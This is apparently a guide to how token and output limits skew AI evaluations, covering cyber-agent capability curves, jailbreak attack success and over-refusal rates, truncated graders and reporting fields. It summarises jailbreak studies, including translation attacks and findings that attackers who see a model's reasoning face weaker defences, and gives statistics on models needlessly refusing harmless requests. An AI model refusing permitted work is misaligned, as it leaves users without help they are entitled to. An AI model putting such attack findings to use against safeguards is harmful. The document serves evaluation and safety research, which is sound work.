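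*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a rule for when to start a new attempt instead of continuing the current one. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of ten independent attempts has the same odds of beating one further attempt, so repeated attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Continuing a run is better only while it gains more than 400 points per tenfold increase. The agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain at larger budgets.

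### Measuring success at several budgets

As with output limits, one set of long runs is enough if the agent doesn't know its budget:

1. Run each task several times at the highest affordable budget, and log the token count at which the agent first succeeds.
2. For each lower budget, count the runs that had succeeded by that point.
3. Plot the success rate against the logarithm of the budget, so that every tenfold increase covers the same distance on the graph.
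4. If the curve is flat at the end, report a plateau. If it is still rising, report the last score as a lower bound.

McFadyen and colleagues measure flatness by comparing the success rate at the highest budget, B, with the rate at half that budget:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the success rate in percent, and g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in the budget. The paper treats a value of g below 1 as a plateau.

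That threshold is very sensitive when there are few tasks. On FrontierMath, each curve is based on 12 tasks with five runs each. One extra success in the second half of the budget raises the success rate by 1.7 points and g by 5.5, which is enough for the curve to be classified as still rising. An evaluator with so few runs should also report the uncertainty of the slope.

A plateau can also come from the rule for ending a run. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a judge model found at least three equivalent submissions in a row. When agents got no feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, 98.1% of runs ended this way and 1.9% used up their tokens. Raising the budget alone would have changed little, but pushing the agents to try something different might have made more difference. On TerminalBench, where agents work in a command-line terminal, 34.5% of runs without feedback did use up their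 tokens.

Estimating scores at smaller budgets from long runs is less reliable if the agent knows its budget. METR reminds agents to submit when they have nearly run out of tokens, and some models' scores jump at that point. With a smaller budget, the reminder would have come earlier. Ryan Greenblatt makes a related criticism in a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He argues that METR's curves show how well an agent does when it is cut off early, which is probably well below the best it could do for the same cost. Such curves understate performance at small budgets and so exaggerate the gain from large ones.

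### An example with three budgets

Suppose an evaluator gives two models 50 hacking tasks and runs each task four times, for 200 runs per model. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model succeeds in 35% of runs. All figures are invented.

| Model | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 100 million | Failed runs that used all 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 126 of 140 |
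| B | 18% | 24% | 24% | 16 of 152 |

Model B looks more dangerous than model A at 1 million tokens, but A looks more dangerous at 100 million, and its success rate has risen by ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens. The evaluator should report that A succeeds in at least 30% of runs. If every run that used up its tokens had eventually succeeded, the figure would be 93%, so the test can't show that A would stay below 35% with more tokens.

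B's success rate stopped rising at 10 million tokens. Even if all 16 of its unfinished runs had succeeded, its rate would have reached only 32%, which supports the conclusion that B is below the threshold for single attempts at these tasks. If an attacker could try each task four times, the evaluator would also need to count the tasks on which at least one run succeeded, and that share could be well above 35%.

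### Cyber tests with up to 100 million tokens

In the March 2026 tests, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models released since November 2025 gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, the software that runs the agent and manages its tools.

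AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance did not plateau.

Budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) at which it succeeds 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. Across models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

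The 14-hour estimate is rough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task AISI tested.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its published trend, although it says this understates what models can do. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so harder tasks would be more useful than a larger budget for measuring what it can do.

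A low limit may also distort the gap between models. On 70 cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. If the earlier models make better use of extra tokens, the gap could be larger at 50 million tokens.

### METR's and CAISI's budgets

METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, each with a token and time limit, after which METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the task set also limits the estimates for the strongest models.

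For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then. The model used the extra tokens productively, but gains were modest beyond 5 million. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and concluded that a higher budget was unlikely to help. METR counted unfinished runs as failures at every budget, so the modest gains beyond 5 million tokens are good evidence that this model had plateaued with this scaffold.

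The result differs from AISI's, but so do the tasks and scaffolds, and AISI notes that its findings may not apply to all software engineering. A sufficient budget can also soon become too small. METR had chosen an earlier limit of 2 million tokens so that it wouldn't hold agents back, but a reply in the 2025 discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* said that choice might be outdated.

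CAISI counts tokens differently. Most of an agent's input is old text, because each step normally sends the conversation so far to the model again. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore uses weighted tokens:

W = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

CAISI's budget of 1 million weighted tokens can't be compared directly with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 tokens of new input, but rereads so much that its total input reaches 10 million. The plain count is 10.1 million tokens, while the weighted count is 100,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 346,000. This run would use about a third of CAISI's budget, but about four times AISI's limit if that limit counts all input.

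CAISI set a budget of 1 million weighted tokens for two of its benchmarks, 500,000 for the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and 300 messages for a test of writing software exploits. It says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Since it published one budget per benchmark, readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the budget.

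Equal budgets make CAISI's comparisons between models fairer, but they don't make the costs equal. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both solved, DeepSeek's model cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

### Gains outside cybersecurity

McFadyen and colleagues compared typical evaluation budgets with much larger ones. The last column, calculated from their averages, shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the budgets grew by very different factors.

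| Benchmark | Typical budget | Highest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

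Scores on TerminalBench were still rising at 10 million tokens for all six models. The gain there seems small, but the budget grew by only about a third. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times the usual one made almost no difference. The FrontierMath gain amounts to between one and two of the 12 tasks, and it varied widely between models.

Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less to their using fewer tokens. An evaluation with a small fixed budget may therefore understate the newest model's ability more than its predecessor's, and make progress look slower than it is.

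Their curves can't show whether extra tokens make answers worse, because a task counts as solved once any submission is right, even if later ones are wrong. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### When more reasoning doesn't help

Microsoft's *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested nine models on the usual mathematics problems and a range of other tasks. The benefit of more computation varied by task and shrank as problems became harder, so a model that improves quickly with a larger budget on easy problems may not do so on hard ones. Longer outputs were sometimes a sign that a model was struggling, which makes the length of a response poor evidence of progress.

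More reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found little sign of this on existing benchmarks, and models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic as they reasoned for longer. The paper then introduced five main tasks to find conditions under which accuracy falls, counting a decline only if it exceeded two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The results show that the effect is real, but not how common it is in ordinary use, because the tasks were designed to trigger it.

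Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and neither contradicts the cyber results. An agent that can run an exploit and see it fail can notice its mistakes, which a model reasoning alone may be unable to do. The newer results also differ from Microsoft's on task difficulty. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and AISI's cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly on the harder tasks. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

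An evaluator should test longer reasoning and more steps separately, and score both the answer the agent finally submits and the best one it produced. If the final answers get worse with a larger budget, a user who lets the agent run on will be worse off, but an attacker who can test each answer may still benefit.

### Choosing the largest budget to test

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) argue in *Beyond Success Rate* that peak scores under generous budgets are an incomplete measure for security agents, because every reasoning step and tool call costs something in real use. For a company choosing a product, the relevant budget is what it would spend per task.

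A test meant to rule out misuse needs a budget based on what a determined attacker could afford. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost up to $20 for most tasks and nearly $100 for a few. Criminals could easily pay these amounts for a valuable target. The evaluator pays much more because it has to run many tasks several times each. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,600 for one model.

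Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending.

The budget with the lowest cost per success can still be too low to rule out a capability. Suppose 100 runs at $2 each produce 10 successes, and 100 runs at $10 each produce 40. Each success costs $20 at the lower budget and $25 at the higher one. An evaluator who stopped at the lower budget would report a success rate of 10% instead of 40%, although an extra $5 per success would hardly deter an attacker.

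The cost of human work is another reference point for setting a model's budget. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* (joelbkr), a post by METR researchers, proposes letting an agent spend until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a human would on the same task. On one machine-learning benchmark, agents spend a few dollars at most on tasks that would take a human a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars. METR (2026) also suggests money as a more natural unit than time for comparing what agents and people spend.

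This also helps interpret rising costs. Redwood Research distinguishes agents that cost more because they complete larger tasks from agents that cost more relative to a human doing the same task. A tenfold increase in spending may still be worthwhile in the first case, but in the second the agent could eventually become too expensive to be useful.

Prices also fall over time. A budget that only a government could afford today may be within reach of a criminal group in a few years, and developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Testing with budgets well above what attackers would spend now makes sense for these models in particular.

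### Extrapolating beyond the tested range

If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, extending it in a straight line gives only an uncertain estimate of performance at larger budgets. Model A in the example would reach 40% at 1 billion tokens if it kept gaining ten points with each tenfold increase. But a success rate can't exceed 100%, so the gains must eventually shrink, and the data up to 100 million tokens don't show at what budget that happens.

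Researchers have also expected performance to level off sooner than it did. METR's staff thought agents would soon stop improving on a set of machine-learning research tasks, but performance kept rising as the staff added attempts. Performance within a single attempt did usually level off over time, so an extrapolation from single attempts would have missed what repeated attempts could achieve.

A larger budget also has no effect if the agent doesn't use it. On a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to train a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several OpenAI models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Before extrapolating, an evaluator should check how much of the budget the failed runs used.

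How long a task takes people can give a rough idea of whether a token budget is plausible. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that tasks that take people longer also require more tokens. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions. A model's failure on a week-long task with 10 million tokens is therefore weak evidence about its ability. The relationship varies a lot between tasks, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

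AISI lists predicting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open problem. An evaluator can at least test a prediction within the measured range, by fitting a line to the results up to 10 million tokens and comparing its prediction for 100 million with the measured score. If the prediction is far off, the line shouldn't be used for larger budgets. A close prediction gives some support for extrapolating slightly beyond 100 million tokens, but very little for extrapolating to 10 billion.

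## Measuring refusals and harmful answers under a limit

An empty reply scores zero on a mathematics question but can get full marks on a request for help with a crime, because it contains nothing harmful.

Safety evaluators usually send a model both harmful requests, often reworded to get past its safeguards (a jailbreak), and harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a grader judges the model to have fulfilled, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. If the evaluator counts empty replies as refusals, the attack success rate falls and the over-refusal rate rises. Both rates change in the same way when a model is overcautious, so the evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether the model was cautious or ran out of tokens.

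A limit can also make a model look more harmful than it is. A model may restate a harmful request and reason through how someone would carry it out before refusing. If the limit stops it there and the software passes the unfinished reasoning to the grader as the reply, the model is scored on text it might never have returned.

### One run with three attack success rates

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests. The limit leaves 80 replies empty, and the grader finds 30 harmful answers among the other 120.

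| Treatment of the 80 empty replies | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as safe | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| Leave out | 30 of 120, or 25% |
| Count as harmful | 110 of 200, or 55% |

As with accuracy, the lowest and highest figures are bounds on what the model would have done with enough tokens to finish. Under some scoring methods, the published result would be one of these bounds. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, treats "no output" as a refusal and therefore as non-harmful, which would give a result of 15% here.

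Keyword matching, an older method, would give at least 55%. It counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so it counts an empty reply as a success. The method is unreliable even for complete replies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. The success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were. Many replies from one of the tested models only translated the request back into English.

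The 25% is probably too low. A refusal takes a sentence or two, while detailed help is much longer, so a limit is more likely to cut off replies that would have been harmful. A medical safety test shows a similar pattern. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight models 500 conversations each, in which a seriously ill user plans to self-treat and asks three times for medication advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote by far the longest replies, gave unsafe advice in the most conversations (97.2%), and was the only model to reach the 2,000-token limit. This is only one model out of eight, and reply length may reflect style as much as willingness to help.

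The limit hardly affected this study. It cut off four of Gemini's 1,500 replies, and Jamil and Schmitt recalculated the results without them. They also dropped the four conversations containing those replies, which was sensible because the model reads its first reply, even if cut off, before writing its second. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 97.2% to 97.4%.

Cut-offs lower the measured success rate more when the evaluator tries each attack several times and counts it as successful if any attempt works. In the earlier example, ten attempts with a 5% chance each had a 40% chance of at least one success. If the limit leaves four of the ten replies empty, the chance drops to 26%, assuming that the cut-offs are unrelated to what the model would have answered.

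### Which missing replies are refusals

Some empty replies are refusals, because many providers run filters that block requests or replies. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three places where a refusal can arise: a filter on the request, the model's reply, and a filter on the output. In a set of difficult but harmless requests sent to Claude Opus 5, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% and the model wrote a refusal to another 6.2%. An evaluator who counted only written refusals would have missed almost three quarters of the refusals.

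An evaluator should count a missing reply as a refusal only if the log records a refusal or a filter. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate text-based environments, lists 3,696 refusals by providers separately from 90 replies that were still empty or faulty after an identical retry. It counts both groups as failures, since a simulator that returns nothing is useless. A test of harmful requests would need to treat them differently, counting a refusal as a success and an empty reply as missing data.

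A badly chosen reasoning limit can produce many missing answers. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models choose between two actions, one of which is safe but less useful to the business. Gemini gave no usable choice in 0.20% of cases normally and in 44.51% when the researchers limited its reasoning. They attribute the increase to the limit and advise caution with the results. They also count a missing choice as an evaluation error, which avoids attributing to the model a harmful choice it did not make.

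Searching for refusal phrases is a poor substitute for checking the log. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. Its refusal rate was 32.8% when measured by searching for such openings, but 20.9% when a grader judged the whole reply. A limit that stopped the model just after its opening would make many of these answers look like refusals.

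### Response length before reasoning models

Researchers knew that length affects attack success rates before reasoning models were common. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compared 18 methods of attack on 33 models and defences. They defined the attack success rate so that the number of generated tokens, T, is part of the formula:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is one of N test prompts, f_T(xᵢ) is the model's response after T tokens, y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and c is 1 if the grader finds that behaviour in the response and 0 if not. Changing only T moved the rate by up to 30% when the grader searched for fixed phrases. Earlier papers had used different values of T, so Mazeika and colleagues considered comparisons between their results effectively meaningless.

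Phrase matching has this sensitivity because a short response may end before the model reaches a refusal phrase, and the grader then records a success. Mazeika and colleagues set T to 512 for every model and introduced a grader that depends less on length. They also tested graders on responses that begin with a refusal and then help anyway, and many older graders failed.

A standard limit of 512 tokens made sense for the models of 2024, but it would be a poor choice for many reasoning models. For example, Qwen3-8B finished only 37.4% of grade-school word problems within that limit.

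In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, which first appeared in March 2025, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) found that the field still had no common standard for token limits. Some evaluators fixed the number of tokens the model generates, and others fixed the number the grader reads. Beyer and colleagues recommend grading the complete response, up to the token that ends the model's turn, because ordinary users see complete responses. This is the right default for a chat product, but the evaluator must still decide what to do with a response that never reaches that token.

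They also want evaluators to report over-refusal alongside safety, which would help expose truncation. A model that returns nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, but evaluators could see from its results on harmless requests that something was wrong.

Prompt length also matters. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of text generation from document collections, reports that longer or noisier prompts made a reasoning model reason for longer, and that 42 of 234 first attempts (17.9%) came back empty. Many jailbreaks wrap a short request in a long story or a set of examples. Under a fixed limit, such an attack could seem weaker than a short one just because it leaves the model fewer tokens for its answer.

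Evaluators also disagree about what counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that many took their criterion from an existing dataset or grader without stating it. In one comparison, the choice of grader changed which of two models seemed more robust. Different criteria or graders may therefore explain the whole difference between two published rates, even if the token limits also differed.

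### Graders that run out of tokens

The grader is often a language model too, and it can run out of tokens in the same way if it reasons before giving a verdict. An evaluator may set the grader's limit too low because a grade is only a number or a word.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models to rate 100 prompts, half of them harmful, from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful).

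| Grader | Valid scores at 16 tokens | Valid scores at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

With a limit of 16 tokens, the models used all of them on reasoning and returned empty text. Each model separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly when the limit was 500.

Leong found the problem by accident during an initial screening with a limit of 16 tokens, when 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as harmful. Leong first suspected a side effect of the models' training, but for the reasoning models the cause was Leong's own software, which scored every empty reply as 1 (harmful) without giving an error message. Scoring empty replies as 0 would have let every harmful prompt through, also without an error message.

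Harmful prompts needed a higher limit than harmless ones. Leong fitted a curve to the share of valid scores from o3 at low effort:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀)))

T is the output limit, T₅₀ is the limit at which half of the prompts get a valid score, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. T₅₀ was 46 tokens for harmless prompts and 117 for harmful ones. The harmful prompts also had extra text attached to mislead safety classifiers, so the difference may come from their length or that text rather than from their harmfulness.

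Whatever the cause, the gap would make a quick check misleading. With a limit of 80 tokens, the curve predicts valid scores for over 99% of the harmless prompts, but o3 gave valid scores to only 13% of the harmful ones. An evaluator who tried the grader on a few harmless prompts would conclude that it worked. If the software then treated empty grades as harmful, the grader would seem to detect nearly every harmful prompt, although it had scored few of them.

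An empty grade is therefore missing data, and no default value is a safe substitute. The evaluator can send the same saved text to the grader again with a higher limit, without rerunning the tested model. Leong's graders rated prompts, but graders that rate replies can fail in the same way. Leong's three graders are also older models, and Leong did not test whether the thresholds apply to others, so each new grader needs its own check on both harmful and harmless examples.

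Empty grades can also be hidden in a general category. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer from retrieved documents. Its grader sorted 4,065 apparent refusals by type but returned nothing for about 160 of them (4%), which the researchers counted as "other". They read a selection of the "other" responses, and most looked like safety refusals. They don't say why the grades were empty. A separate row for empty grades would have shown readers how many there were.

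A grader doesn't necessarily need long reasoning. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to classify text as harmful or harmless. One version learned from reasoning that averaged about 300 tokens, and another from single sentences of about 15 tokens. Both had an F1 score of 0.841 on standard safety benchmarks, compared with 0.832 for a version without reasoning. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

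The short version did less well with safety policies it had not seen in training. It scored 0.854 on them, compared with 0.878 for long reasoning and 0.845 for no reasoning, so it kept only about a quarter of the benefit of long reasoning. The results also don't support tight limits, because the short version had learned to reach a verdict after one sentence, whereas cutting the long version off after 15 tokens would normally leave no verdict.

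### Whether reasoning itself changes safety

Changing how long a model reasons may change how it responds to harmful requests. Evaluators need to separate this effect from the effect of missing replies, and one way to do so is to grade forced answers.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) stopped the reasoning of four open-weight models, of roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its natural length and generated eight answers from each point. They measured disagreement among the answers as the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This value is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. It was below 0.2 for every model after 20% of the reasoning. A value of 0.19 corresponds to 95% of the answers going the same way.

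Even at the first reasoning token, a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal state whether the final answer would be a refusal, with 76% to 88% accuracy (averaged over refusals and non-refusals). The internal states for the two outcomes were easy to tell apart at the start, harder in the middle and easier again at the end. This U-shaped pattern doesn't mean that the models changed their decision halfway and then changed it back.

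Ri and colleagues also compared answers with reasoning on and off, using the majority outcome of 32 answers per prompt. At least 70% of prompts kept the same outcome. Reasoning made three of the models more willing to answer, which improved their results on harmless requests but worsened them on harmful ones, while GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious on both. No model improved on both, so reasoning mainly shifted the balance between harmful answers and needless refusals.

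The conclusion that models deliberate little about safety fits most of this evidence, but not all of it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) generated five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each trace. Answers that shared a trace agreed with each other more than answers that shared only a prompt, so the reasoning did influence the outcome. The study then examined 32 prompts per model for which the reasoning mattered most. One model distilled from DeepSeek R1 usually settled the outcome within the first few sentences of reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B settled it gradually.

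The two studies are compatible if most prompts have an obvious outcome and a minority depend on how the reasoning goes. Cutting the reasoning short is most likely to change the result for borderline requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues left out the small share of reasoning that did not finish within their limit, so we can't tell from their results how those cases would have ended.

This suggests that when a response is cut off, forcing an answer will often show whether a small open-weight model would have refused. The forced answer is weaker evidence of how harmful the model's help would have been, because Ri and colleagues recorded only whether the model refused. More reasoning might make a harmful answer more accurate without changing whether the model gives it.

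OpenAI researchers had earlier reported a larger benefit. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer under a variety of attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, although the models had not been specially trained against them. The researchers also report important exceptions and new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

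Later work narrowed the claim. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but only if the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. They add that hiding the reasoning does not fully protect a model that uses tools or that an attacker can trick into revealing it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust, because the attack then resembles material the model learned to handle in training. If so, results from a well-defended commercial model may not carry over to a weaker one.

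The disagreement is partly about which text counts as output. An attacker using a commercial model with hidden reasoning sees only the answer. Anyone running an open-weight model can also read the reasoning, so harmful reasoning is a real risk there, and evaluators have good reason to grade it. They should score it separately from the answer, because a model that reasons about a harmful method and then refuses differs from one that gives the method as its answer.

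Truncation can look like the benefit that Zaremba and colleagues describe. Suppose that at low effort, a model leaves 8 of 200 replies to harmful requests unfinished and answers 48 of the other 192 harmfully, so the attack success rate over all 200 is 24%. At high effort, with the same output limit, it leaves 80 unfinished and answers 30 of the other 120 harmfully, which lowers the rate to 15%. The attack success rate falls by nine points, but a quarter of the finished replies are harmful in both cases. To test whether reasoning makes a model safer, the evaluator has to raise the limit along with the effort, or force an answer at every reasoning length, as Wu and colleagues did with a form of budget forcing.

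### Five separate counts

An evaluator can separate these effects by putting every response into exactly one of five groups: refused, answered harmfully, answered harmlessly, cut off, or ungraded. The procedure is the same for harmful and harmless requests.

1. Choose an output limit on a sample that includes both kinds of request and the longest attack prompts. Test the grader's limit separately.
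2. Save the stop reason, the visible reply and any reasoning in different fields. Give the grader only the visible reply, unless the test also covers reasoning that users can read.
3. Count responses as refused if the log names a filter or a refusal, and note how many came from filters.
4. Grade all other visible text. If a reply broke off after it had already given harmful help, count it as answered harmfully, because more tokens can't take the help back. Put all other cut-off responses in the cut-off group, even those that open with a refusal, since the model might have gone on to help.
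5. Put finished replies without a valid grade in the ungraded group, and send them to the grader again with a higher limit.
6. Continue the cut-off responses from their saved text with a higher limit where possible, and count again.

Generating fresh replies until one finishes is riskier in a safety test than in a mathematics test. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak and used a language model to grade the replies. They found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request they found at least one success for half of the requests. Evaluators who have to regenerate replies should therefore give every request the same number of attempts.

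Suppose the evaluator in the first example continues the 80 cut-off responses and also runs 200 harmless requests with the same settings. These results are invented.

| Group | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 118 | 12 |
| Answered harmfully | 52 | 0 |
| Answered harmlessly | 14 | 180 |
| Cut off | 12 | 7 |
| Ungraded | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The attack success rate is at least 26% (52 of 200), and it would be 34% if all 16 cut-off and ungraded responses were harmful. The earlier range was 15% to 55%, and the 15% that the evaluator might have published is at least 11 points too low.

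The over-refusal rate is between 6% and 10%, depending on how we count the eight harmless requests without a result. Seven of these have cut-off replies, which are still failures for the people who asked. Training the model to refuse less often would not fix those replies, but a higher token limit might.

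## Reporting the budget with the score

A reader who knows only that a model scored 78% can't tell whether the output limit affected the result. They also need to know the token limit and how many responses reached it. The evaluator usually has both figures in the log, so reporting them takes little more than a few lines of text.

### Four facts about length

Verma recommends reporting every accuracy figure with the output limit, the distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit, and the stopping conditions.

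Readers can use the token limit to check whether a correct answer could have fitted, but they need the actual response lengths to see whether the model used the tokens available. Verma prefers the median and high percentiles to the average, which a few very long responses can distort. Percentiles also show how many responses a lower limit would have cut off. For example, if the 90th percentile is 6,000 tokens, a limit of 6,000 would have cut off about one response in ten.

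The share at the limit shows how far the score could rise if cut-off responses counted as wrong.

Stopping conditions are easy to overlook because most responses end when the model produces its end marker. Some evaluation programs also stop a response when chosen text appears, such as "Question:", to prevent the model from inventing and answering further questions. A reasoning model may write the same text while restating the problem. Its response then ends early with a normal stop reason, so the truncation rate doesn't include it.

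### What to add for reasoning models and agents

Verma also recommends separating reasoning tokens from answer tokens where possible. Reasoning models and agents need several other fields as well.

| Field | What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | The setting, and any reasoning budget | A limit that is ample at medium effort may be too low at high effort |
| Reasoning and answer tokens | A separate median for each | Shows how much of the limit was left for the answer |
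| Scoring rule | How cut-off and empty responses count | The same run can score 48% or 80% |
| Reruns | Which responses, at what limit, and whether they continued or started again | A fresh attempt may succeed by luck |
| Total agent budget | Tokens, steps, time and money per attempt, and how many failed attempts used them up | An agent may have failed only because it ran out |
| Cost | Amount spent, prices, and what the total includes | Allows comparisons at equal cost, and a rough estimate of token use |
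| Version, provider and date | The exact model, who ran it and when | Limits and defaults differ between providers and change over time |

Evaluators need to report which tokens a budget counts as well as its size. McFadyen and colleagues state that their budgets include input, output and reasoning tokens but exclude those of the model that judges the answers. They also report a 90-minute time limit on each call to a model and say that they reran every attempt that hit it, so readers know that no failure in the final data came from that limit.

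An evaluation can differ from its plan, for example if evaluators plan five attempts per task but have the budget for only three. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, includes an explanation of any such difference. It also covers how evaluators measure the tokens, money and time they use, and what they leave out.

One set of fields may not be enough for a whole benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that tasks in the same benchmark can use different settings and different rules for which responses count in the total. It recommends a separate record for each scored task, including the output limit and stop sequences. If an evaluator averages scores from a multiple-choice task with a 1,000-token limit and a programming task with a 32,000-token limit, a single overall truncation rate could hide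 frequent truncation in one of them.

### A filled-in example

The run below is invented. The model has open weights, so the evaluator could continue unfinished responses from their saved text.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, run on vLLM, 3 November 2026 |
| Task | 500 mathematics problems, one response each, no tools |
| Effort setting | High, with no separate reasoning budget |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together |
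| Cut off at this limit | 20 of 500 (4%), all while reasoning |
| Reruns | The 20 continued up to 64,000 tokens; 14 finished, 6 of them correctly |
| Still cut off | 6 of 500 (1.2%), of which 5 were loops |
| Final lengths | Median 6,400 tokens, 95th percentile 29,800 |
| Reasoning and answer | Medians of 5,900 and 450 tokens |
| Stopping conditions | End marker or output limit; no stop sequences; no timeouts |
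| Scoring rule | Unfinished responses count as wrong |
| Score | 396 of 500, or 79.2% (standard error 1.8 points) |
| Score at the first limit | 390 of 500, or 78.0% |
| Upper bound | 402 of 500, or 80.4%, if all six unfinished responses were right |
| Cost | 4.6 million output tokens; 4 GPU-hours at $3, or $12 |

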